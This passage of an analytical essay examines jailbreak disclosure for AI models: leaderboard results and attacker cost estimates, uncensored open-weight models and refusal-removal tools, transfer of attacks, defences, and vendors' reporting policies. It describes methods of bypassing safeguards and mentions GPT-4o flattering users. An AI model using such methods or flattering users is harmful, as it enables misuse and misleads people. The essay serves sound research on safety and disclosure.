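About 77 per cent of the attacks the expert chose were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and 46 per cent were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the expert had not tailored them to either model. None of them were universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

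The costs need more care. The $58 and $278 are averages, which the researchers got by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This makes a model look cheap to break if many of those jailbreaks are nearly identical. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. In simplified form:

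cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (1/w) × r

The attacker runs a quick test of each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests, then a full test of 103 only if at least half succeed. In the cost estimate, c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the quick test, w is the chance that a candidate passes both tests, and r increases the cost when the successful candidates are close copies of each other. With invented values of 2 cents an attempt, s = 0.2, w = 0.02 and r = 2, the first reliable jailbreak would cost $54. The researchers estimated $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the four domains where the random search succeeded.

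The $14,200 is a lower limit. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a thousand such attacks would work, and the researchers calculated the minimum cost from that. An attacker who uses a different method might pay much less, or might never succeed. All the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts, which could be the larger expense for someone who has to send hundreds of obviously dangerous requests.

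### How slowly defences spread

Anthropic deployed its layered classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed similar defences that July. A year later, two of their main competitors were still vulnerable to attacks made mostly from public techniques. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. If so, providers can take more than a year to adopt a known defence, which is far longer than deployment takes and probably longer than the other delays for most individual jailbreaks.

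Some of that year may be time spent building safeguards. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards needed more than a year of testing and improvement, so a company that starts later can't just copy a published description, because it has to train classifiers for its own model and adjust them until customers can tolerate the refusals. A shared severity scale, like the one the Frontier Model Forum has drafted, might help companies decide which weaknesses to deal with first, but they would still have to train and adjust their own classifiers.

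The results for biology suggest that developers' priorities matter too. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, including the two that failed in every other domain. The expert's attacks produced ten on SpaceXAI's previous model, Grok 4.3, but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. SpaceXAI evidently improved its defences in one domain between versions, though the test can't show whether it did so deliberately.

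The leaderboard can't show how individual fixes spread between companies, because it compares models at a single point in time and nobody has shown that Anthropic or OpenAI ever had to fix these particular combinations. To measure the delay between companies' fixes, researchers would have to report the same jailbreak to every affected company on the same day and retest each model weekly. FAR.AI shared an unredacted version of its report with the companies before publication, so a dated retest of the 448 and 249 jailbreaks would be a good start.

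The researchers also did not check two things that matter for judging the fixes: how often each model refuses harmless requests, and whether the jailbroken answers were correct. Anthropic deliberately set some of Fable 5's classifiers to block too much, so part of the gap may come from how much inconvenience each company accepts. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite recent research that found this effect disappears as models become more capable.

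Finally, the attacks did not adapt to the models' responses, so a perfect result is weak evidence of how the models would fare against the persistent attackers in Cisco's tests. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's later tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Results since July are mixed. On 21 August, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reported another technique that worked on the same two companies' models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is the company's own assessment.

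SpaceXAI may have started to catch up. In the August ranking by F5 (2026), a security vendor with its own testing method, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 was third, ahead of Claude Opus 5, which would be a large improvement within months. However, some models' scores fell by 10 to 18 points between the May and August editions although the models had not changed, so a company's rank can change even when no model has.

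## What does publication change when the weights are already public?

Unlike the provider of a hosted model, the developer of an open-weight model can't fix a jailbreak in copies that people have already downloaded. It can release a better version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. So the usual reason for delaying publication, that a fix is on the way, applies only to people who will switch to the new version.

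### Why nobody can recall a released model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It couldn't roll back every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If OpenAI deleted it there, the existing copies would still work and their owners could pass them on.

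Whoever runs the model controls every safeguard around it. A developer can publish classifiers alongside the weights, but the user doesn't have to run them. The user decides whether to keep logs, and no company can ban someone who doesn't need an account. Refusal training is part of the model, so it comes with every copy, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as often easy to reverse with access to the weights.

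Honest operators can still protect themselves. A bank that runs an open-weight chatbot for its customers can add a classifier or switch to a newer version. But the developer may not know that the bank uses its model, in which case it can't warn the bank privately.

### Comparison with unsupported devices

The closest equivalent in ordinary technology to a model with public weights is a product that no longer receives updates, such as an old home router whose maker has gone out of business. A flaw in the router remains for as long as the router is in use. Publishing the flaw gives attackers a lasting method, but also gives owners a reason to replace the router.

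This comparison works fairly well for the bank. If hidden instructions in an email could make its chatbot reveal customers' data, the bank would want to know and could replace the model.

The comparison with old routers fails for someone who downloaded the model to misuse it, because he has no reason to replace it. Attackers who target old routers have to find ones that belong to other people, and fewer remain as the devices break. Someone misusing an open-weight model needs only his own copy, which keeps working, although it becomes less valuable as better models appear.

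A router's flaw may also be an attacker's only way into it. But someone who has a model's weights may not need a jailbreak, because they can modify the model so that it stops refusing, or download a copy that somebody else has already modified.

### How many uncensored models people share

People usually call these modified copies "uncensored" models, and several researchers have counted them on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched more than 700,000 language models for them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched models' names and descriptions for telltale words. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a similar search, then used GPT-5 to sort the results and separated original models from repackaged copies. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, gives the number of models listed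 for one popular method of removing refusals.

| Source | Data up to | Models found | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | March 2025 | 11,598 | New models rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Fastest in late 2024, then slower |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | New originals rose from about 89 to about 338 a month |
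| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000, one method only | About 600 in 2024 |

We can't combine these totals into one series. The count up to March 2025 is larger than the count up to September 2025, so the searches or definitions must differ. Also, nobody at 10a Labs checked GPT-5's labels by hand. But all four sources describe rapid growth over part of the period.

Uncensored models mostly do what their makers claim. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 uncensored models and five ordinary ones. The uncensored models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average, and the ordinary ones with 19.2 per cent. Nearly all the requests were plain questions with no jailbreak attempt. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that two uncensored models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of terrorism-related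 requests. However, a model that complies may still give a wrong answer.

The jump in the 10a Labs figures came after somebody published a tool that automates the modification. People uploaded about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. This comparison is one of the closest things to a before-and-after count for AI, although it covers models rather than attacks.

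The tool was probably not the only cause. It accounted for 54 per cent of new uncensored models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, people using other methods made about 155 models a month, well above the earlier 89. The tool would then account for roughly three quarters of the increase, though some of its users might have made their models with another method if it had not existed.

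The use of uncensored models seems to have grown more because they became easier to run than because more of them were made. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that were built to use such models. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began to accelerate in mid-2025, when the models became simpler to install on an ordinary computer, months before the tool appeared. GPT-5 labelled a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious.

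### Does one more jailbreak add anything?

With so many uncensored models available, another published jailbreak for an open-weight model may add very little. An uncensored copy keeps working, needs no special prompt, and leaves no record with a provider. In the earlier formula for harm, the capability gain m would be close to zero. Michigan Public describes a cybercrime forum user who asked how to get around a model's refusals so that he could make scam calls. Another user recommended the modification tool instead of a jailbreak.

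If attackers have no use for the jailbreak, keeping it secret mainly harms honest operators like the bank. FAR.AI's disclosure policy fits this view. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) explains that FAR.AI's researchers report flaws to developers when a patch is possible, but share unpatchable ones with the wider community.

The main objection is that the available uncensored models may be much weaker than the model with the new jailbreak. In the 10a Labs data, 41 per cent of these models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop or a home graphics card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Hadley reports that others have removed refusals from a predecessor of K3 with a trillion parameters, but few people could run a model of that size at home, so most would need somebody to host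 it for them.

In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. For someone without expensive hardware, a published prompt that works on the ordinary hosted version of a model could be more useful than thousands of small uncensored models. That advantage may be shrinking, since 10a Labs found a company that sells access to uncensored models. It also found 110 programs that mention the messaging app Telegram, and some of them let people use such models without installing anything.

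A public prompt made it convenient to jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every dangerous request that Struppek and colleagues made directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, V3.2, worked unchanged in all of their tests. They estimate that using it takes an attacker about 15 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas Hadley notes that removing a model's refusals can make it measurably worse.

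Struppek and colleagues ran these tests through DeepSeek's own hosted service. DeepSeek could therefore have blocked the prompt for everyone who used that service, but not in downloaded copies. FAR.AI's policy doesn't clearly address jailbreaks that can be patched in one place but not the other.

Other open-weight models have such weak safeguards that attackers may need neither a jailbreak nor a modified copy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help develop exploits for software flaws. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American testers found the same weakness in Kimi K3.

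Not all open-weight models fail this easily. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that in a 2025 test by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when testers used a jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists gpt-oss among the American models, so one of the better-protected models was open-weight. A new jailbreak for a model like that could substantially help someone who can't modify it.

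An example with invented numbers combines the two views. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a large open-weight model. Of these, 600 can already use an equally good uncensored copy, 300 can't but would paste a published prompt into the hosted version, and 100 would do neither. Publishing a jailbreak helps only the 300, because the 600 don't need it. If a cheap website then offers the uncensored model to anyone with a browser, and 270 of the 300 would use it, publication helps only 30. To estimate the real numbers, researchers would need to know how many attackers can use an uncensored model of the same quality, which depends on hardware, price and skill as well as on how many such models exist.

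### Techniques that also work on hosted models

A jailbreak found on an open-weight model may also work on a hosted one. An attacker can develop it on his own computer, where no provider can see his failed attempts, and then use the finished version on the hosted model.

Researchers disagree about how reliably attacks transfer from open models to closed ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites studies in which prompts generated automatically for open models also worked on closed ones. It also examines whether defenders could use the same effect by having small models help catch jailbreaks aimed at large ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these automatically generated attacks don't transfer consistently to companies' closed models.

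Both can be right, because the result depends on which two models researchers compare. *JailBound* (2026) developed jailbreaks on one of Alibaba's Qwen models and tried them on many others. The success rate averaged about 44 per cent across five models from the same Qwen generation and about 35 per cent across four of Meta's Llama models, although the two groups' ranges overlapped. The rate was lowest on Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted models, with Google's Gemini in between. Similarly, on the FAR.AI leaderboard, attacks built from public techniques worked on Gemini but not on Claude or GPT.

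Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer an explanation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the original model and if the two models represented text in similar ways internally. In JailBound, however, the prompts most aggressively optimised for the original model transferred less well than another set, possibly because they were fitted too closely to that model's quirks.

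A researcher who plans to publish a jailbreak because nobody can patch the open-weight model should first check whether the attack also works on hosted models. If it does, publishing it exposes systems that their providers could have fixed.

### What a developer can still do

Because releasing weights is irreversible, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what developers do beforehand. OpenAI assessed how well gpt-oss-120b resisted modification and found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical biological work. But other open-weight models scored about as well, so by this measure the release gave attackers little new.

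Tests like this are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful purposes before release. Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own models' safeguards and publish the results, and says he knows of no major release that came with such a test. OpenAI's work is at least a partial exception. Testing doesn't make a model safer unless the developer is willing to delay or cancel the release.

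A developer can also offer a model on its own servers before releasing the weights. Moonshot began hosting Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The British and American testers published their preliminary assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. Four days may be enough to postpone a release, but probably not to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

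#### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Some developers try to stop a model from learning dangerous subjects. A jailbreak can get a model to output what it has learned, so publishing a jailbreak should do less harm if the model never learned those subjects.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They filtered the training data for some of the models, removing documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

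The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier kinds of safeguards, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, such as text from a scientific paper. Another safeguard helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both retraining and information in the prompt.

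These models were small and far from the best of their size, so the result may not apply to leading models. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works better for whole areas of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity. It's unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

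#### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also train a model to keep refusing after someone modifies it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with such defences added, against nine types of modification. They tried 40 settings for each model and type of modification, and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by more than a tenth.

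On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst result for every model was above 0.74. Only one defence clearly lowered the worst result, by 0.12, but the model's score on the general test had already fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18. In a separate experiment, a carefully adjusted defence cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 under a weak attack, but every defence left the score at 0.82 or higher under a full-strength attack.

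Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones were about as easy to modify. Defences like these might stop someone who makes a single attempt with few resources, but they don't protect the model for long if one skilled person gets past them and uploads the result publicly.

#### Acting after release

Once a model is public, the developer can ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove uncensored versions. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each original uncensored version an average of 2.4 times, often under other accounts. One account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere. That account and two others had made 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. Removing a few large repackaging accounts should therefore reduce supply more than removing the same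 number of original authors.

Takedowns won't stop a determined attacker, and the maker of the modification tool told NPR that he is working to keep it available if sites start removing these models. But if people use whatever is easiest to install, making uncensored models harder to find could still reduce casual misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that developers also mark their models to trace modified versions, monitor publicly shared versions, and warn each other about new kinds of misuse, though none of this would let them see what someone does with a private copy.

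Finally, the developer can fix the flaw in its next model. DeepSeek apparently did not do so between V3.2 and V4-Pro. Other developers may have done better. Ubicloud, a cloud company, reports that two older sets of published jailbreaks failed against three of the four models it tested. But developers may have trained against those well-known prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Honest users have good reasons to move to a better version, but an attacker can keep using the old one until its abilities fall too far behind those of newer models.

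### What an embargo can and cannot protect

Nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model, so an embargo on a jailbreak can't be set to end when all copies are fixed. A finder who waits until nobody can use the technique may wait until the model is obsolete.

She can still give some people time to act. The developer can protect its own hosted service, other companies that host the model can add classifiers, and providers of different models can check whether the technique works on theirs. A sensible deadline depends on how long they need. If the list of hosts is long, the embargo is more likely to leak, and attackers can move to any host that does nothing. She can't privately warn operators nobody knows about, such as the bank, so some will learn of the danger only when she publishes at least a general description.

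The best time to report a flaw privately is before the developer releases the weights. For Kimi K3, that period lasted 11 days. A fix made then would have reached every copy of the original release, although users could have removed it by modifying their copies.

Open-weight models also limit how long an embargo on a hosted model's jailbreak remains useful. CAISI judged that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. If open-weight models stay four to six months behind, attackers may soon get the same help from an uncensored open-weight model. A provider that takes a year to fix a jailbreak may finish after secrecy has lost most of its benefit.

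## Does publication make developers fix flaws?

Publishing a flaw in ordinary software probably gets it fixed sooner. Nobody has measured the effect for AI models. Several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their official reporting programmes. Publication can also warn other developers, help researchers build defences and inform customers, but much of this is possible without giving the public a working prompt.

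### The effect on software patches

The main estimate comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), who combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They found that once a flaw became public, the chance that a vendor who hadn't yet released a patch would do so at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Open-source vendors also released patches faster than closed-source ones.

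Suppose a vendor has a 1 per cent chance each day of releasing a patch for a secret flaw. Half of such flaws would have a patch after about 69 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5 per cent, half would have one after about 27 days.

A blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), re-analysed the data, which cover 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, however, it found that public flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. It suggests that people tend to report the most serious flaws privately, and that vendors fix serious flaws first. If so, a simple comparison would make publication look useless even if publication sped up every patch.

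A regression can adjust for severity, but not for everything that leads someone to publish. A finder may go public because the vendor has told her the patch is nearly ready, which would make publication look more effective than it is. Or she may go public because the vendor has ignored her for months, which would make publication look less effective than it is.

Publication doesn't guarantee a quick patch. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4 per cent still had no patch 30 days after disclosure. It also cites a study of flaws in Python packages in which developers fixed about 41 per cent only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

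The 2010 study would be hard to repeat with today's public records. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) looked for key dates in the history of several thousand vulnerabilities, nearly all with evidence of exploitation. None of the exploited ones had a recorded date for the vendor receiving or acknowledging a report, so nobody can calculate vendors' response times from these records.

Publication can increase harm even if it leads to a faster fix. Suppose criminals already try to exploit a secret flaw 10 times a day, and the developer would take 60 days to fix it after a private report. They would make 600 attempts before the fix. If publication cuts the delay to 24 days but doubles the attempts to 20 a day, the total falls to 480. If attempts rise to 50 a day, the total is 1,200, twice as many as with a private report. Because the fix comes two and a half times sooner, publication reduces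 the total only if daily attempts stay below 25, which is two and a half times the original rate.

The typical flaw simulated in the honeypot study would easily pass this test because publication barely increased attacks on it, but most of the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras studied would probably fail.

### Would AI developers respond the same way?

AI developers have weaker reasons to respond to publicity about jailbreaks than software vendors have to respond to publicity about vulnerabilities. A hospital that runs vulnerable server software will demand a patch because its own computers are at risk. Most of a chatbot's customers have less reason to complain, because they lose nothing when a stranger jailbreaks it. Fixing the jailbreak with a stricter classifier may even make the product worse for them by blocking more harmless requests. Pressure to fix a jailbreak is more likely to come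 from governments, journalists and business customers worried about their reputation. Customers are often the victims of prompt injection, so AI developers will probably respond to publicity about it more as software vendors do.

Publicity can also produce a poor fix. If a jailbreak is in the news, the quickest response is to block the exact prompt, which often leaves close variants working. A study that recorded only the date of the first fix would count such a fix as a success.

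On the other hand, if publicity does make the provider of a hosted model act sooner, the whole benefit arrives at once.

The evidence from known cases is mixed. DeepSeek released V4-Pro with a weakness to a jailbreak already published for the previous version, but Google's Gemini resisted public prompts that government-backed hackers pasted into it. Private reports can also work, since the UK AI Security Institute helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix flaws it had found. But these developers differ in their resources and in how much they care about misuse, so we can't attribute the results to publication or privacy. A proper test would compare published and privately reported jailbreaks of similar severity at the same company, using the dates of each report and fix.

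### What 264 AI vendors accept

The evidence is better on which reports AI companies say they want. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods, searched for the reporting rules of 264 vendors taken from lists by the research firm Gartner. It found 168 policy documents, some of them only a contact address, and tracked changes up to August 2025. About 40 per cent of the companies ran a bug bounty, which pays people for valid reports.

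Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws at all. The researchers counted how often these policies accepted or excluded each type:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (the model makes things up) | 1 | 6 |

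Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that could hurt them or their customers, such as model extraction, which threatens the developer's intellectual property. They are less willing to accept reports of flaws that could hurt outsiders. The jailbreak figures come from only 11 companies, too few for a precise estimate for the whole industry.

Google gave two reasons for excluding jailbreaks. One was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This leaves out anyone the user attacks with the model's help, although he doesn't gain access to other customers' data. The other was that "fully mitigating" jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". That may well be right, but a partial fix can still be worth having. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiment partly supports them, although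 its attackers couldn't adapt to the defence.

OpenAI argued that model security issues don't suit bug bounties because they are not separate flaws that a company can fix directly. This is a reasonable objection to paying for every jailbreak. At $50,000 each, the 249 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro would have cost Google about $12.5 million, even if many of them exploited the same weakness. But a company can accept reports without paying for them, so the objection doesn't justify having no channel for reporting jailbreaks.

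Other companies objected that they couldn't reproduce the problem consistently, that it had no measurable effect on security, or that the model was behaving as expected. These are sensible reasons to reject some reports, since models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. A universal jailbreak that works on most of a large set of dangerous requests is much harder to dismiss for these reasons.

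Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Toxic content, discrimination and misinformation made up 41 per cent of incidents involving these vendors, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overrepresents the kinds of incidents that journalists like to cover.

Academic publication sometimes took years to influence vendors' rules for reporting flaws. Researchers published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies responded to jailbreaks and prompt injection much faster, perhaps because people discussed them widely on social media after ChatGPT came out.

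A company may do more or less in practice than it says in its policy. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt-injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. Companies promised a response within a stated time in 65 per cent of the policies that covered AI and 31 per cent of the others, but the researchers didn't check whether companies kept these promises. The researchers mention an earlier team that reported a text-encoding attack to several providers of commercial language systems. The team received little response, and most of the providers didn't fix the flaw at the time.

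### Where to report a jailbreak in 2026

The leading developers' rules have changed since that survey. This table is based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account from August 2026 and on OpenAI's own programme pages:

| Developer | Where a finder can report a jailbreak | Whether the finder can publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty for biology; public bounty excludes most jailbreaks | Biology findings only with consent |
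| Anthropic | Private bounty for biological and similar weapons; open channel for hacking with Fable 5 | Bounty findings only with consent; hacking findings once the timing is agreed |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No agreement to sign |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | No agreement to sign |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | No agreement to sign |

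OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required researchers to apply for a place. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. The programme is still private, but OpenAI has since made it permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty covers kinds of misuse other than jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes the company as saying that jailbreaks are out of scope, though it periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI's examples of what it excludes are rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear, specific remedy. A dangerous jailbreak might qualify, but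 an outsider who can't see how the safeguards work may struggle to identify a remedy.

Google's channels are even less suitable for reporting a serious jailbreak. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could label an answer unsafe or report it as unlawful, but couldn't describe the method that had produced it. The labelling option gave no acknowledgement, and the legal form came with a warning that Google might take no action. But Piao and colleagues counted Google among the nine vendors that most actively encouraged reports about AI, because it welcomed reports of other kinds of AI flaws and had a separate programme for abuse.

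Good contacts with developers help only to a degree. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe the flaws are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. Their account draws on inside experience but isn't neutral, since FAR.AI's work depends on developers taking such findings seriously.

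### Barton-Cooper's report to xAI

The best-documented failed report is Barton-Cooper's own. On 9 September 2025, while generating training data for systems that monitor AI agents, he realised that his prompt could also work as a jailbreak. He needed two or three hours to make it reliable on one model and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models.

Barton-Cooper began reporting the flaw through whatever channels he could find. xAI (now SpaceXAI) excluded model issues from its bug bounty and asked for them by email instead. In October he emailed his report, with screenshots of several dangerous answers, and received only an automated reply.

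In 2026 he published a limited account of the jailbreak. He described its components, all of which others had already published, in general terms and withheld the prompt. He offered a fuller private report to developers and government AI institutes. Before publishing, he worried that even the limited account might help someone reconstruct the attack, and that naming the weakest models would show attackers where to try it.

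He also tested the jailbreak on newer models with 179 requests about weapons and hacking. Grok had become much more resistant, and Grok 4.5 gave only one partly complete harmful answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 26 of the 29 hacking requests when its reasoning was off.

The change in Grok is difficult to explain. FAR.AI found hundreds of other universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so its safeguards were not strong in general. SpaceXAI may have fixed this particular weakness after reading the email. But the hacker Pliny the Liberator had independently developed and publicly posted a jailbreak with a similar disguise, so the company could have learned from that instead. Training for the newer model might also have removed the weakness by chance.

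This case is good evidence that a developer can leave a serious report unanswered, and that two people can find similar jailbreaks independently. But the private report may have led to a fix, so the case is weak evidence that private reports fail to produce fixes. It is also a single case, told by someone who wants the reporting system to change.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging reports. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after public criticism. But a company that wants less liability doesn't necessarily ignore reports for fear of lawsuits. SpaceXAI's silence could equally come from a small team or a badly monitored inbox.

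### Other benefits of publication

A published jailbreak can warn developers the finder didn't know how to reach. The same technique often works on several companies' models, and Barton-Cooper's worked unchanged on three of the four he tried. Publication can also help when a company builds its product on somebody else's model. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in a shopping assistant may not know which model it uses, and the shop she reports it to may be unable to fix the model.

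Companies can get the same warning privately. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks. Outsiders don't know how much members use it, and it does little for developers outside the group. It's unclear whether a researcher who has signed an agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic may report the same jailbreak to another company.

Researchers have benefited from published jailbreaks, which both the *Rapid Response* experiment and FAR.AI's leaderboard relied on. Without public examples, developers could still test their own models, but independent researchers would find it harder to check the results or compare companies. General descriptions of jailbreaks are less useful for defence research than for warning people, because defence research needs realistic examples. Developers could share full prompts with approved researchers, but those researchers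 would then depend on the companies for access.

Customers and regulators usually need less detail. A bank choosing a model for customer service would benefit from knowing that one developer fixes reported jailbreaks within days and another takes months, but it doesn't need the prompts. At present it has to rely on outside tests and broad ratings. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The grades reflect an expert panel's judgement of much more than jailbreaks, so the bank can't use them to compare how quickly the companies fix jailbreaks.

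Attackers can use comparisons between models too, as Barton-Cooper recognised. A list of the models with the most unfixed jailbreaks is useful both to careful customers and to criminals deciding which model to use. The risk is smaller if testers first give developers time to respond, and also if criminals could easily find the weak models by trying several.

### The developers' case for confidentiality

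Developers have a strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed, because if only one company can fix it, a finder who has told that company may gain little by telling anyone else. A large reward can give the finder a reason to report the jailbreak instead of posting or selling it.

Developers also have reasons to keep the exact prompt secret after fixing the flaw it exploits. The prompt may still work on a competitor's model, or on the developer's own next model if the weakness returns. Attackers can also adapt it, for instance by adding typing errors, which worked well in Shen and colleagues' tests. Some of the answers testers collect are dangerous even if the prompt no longer works.

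The biology bounties restrict disclosure of much more than prompts and answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's confidentiality agreement also covers findings and communications. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, "even resolved ones". A participant may need permission to say that she found a universal jailbreak in March and the company fixed it in June. That information would help attackers little, but it would show customers and regulators how the company responds.

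Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. The terms are consistent with this, but they don't prove that reputation was the motive. A company might choose a blanket rule because it is simpler for its lawyers than deciding which details are safe, or because a finder might reveal more than she intends.

Strict terms can also drive finders away. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they might not get paid. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints about the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one who was interested in the subject called signing the agreement "a lot to ask". Forum commenters are not a representative sample, and OpenAI may still attract plenty of capable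 applicants. To judge the effect of the terms, we would need to know how many people OpenAI invited, how many refused to sign, and what those who refused did with their findings.

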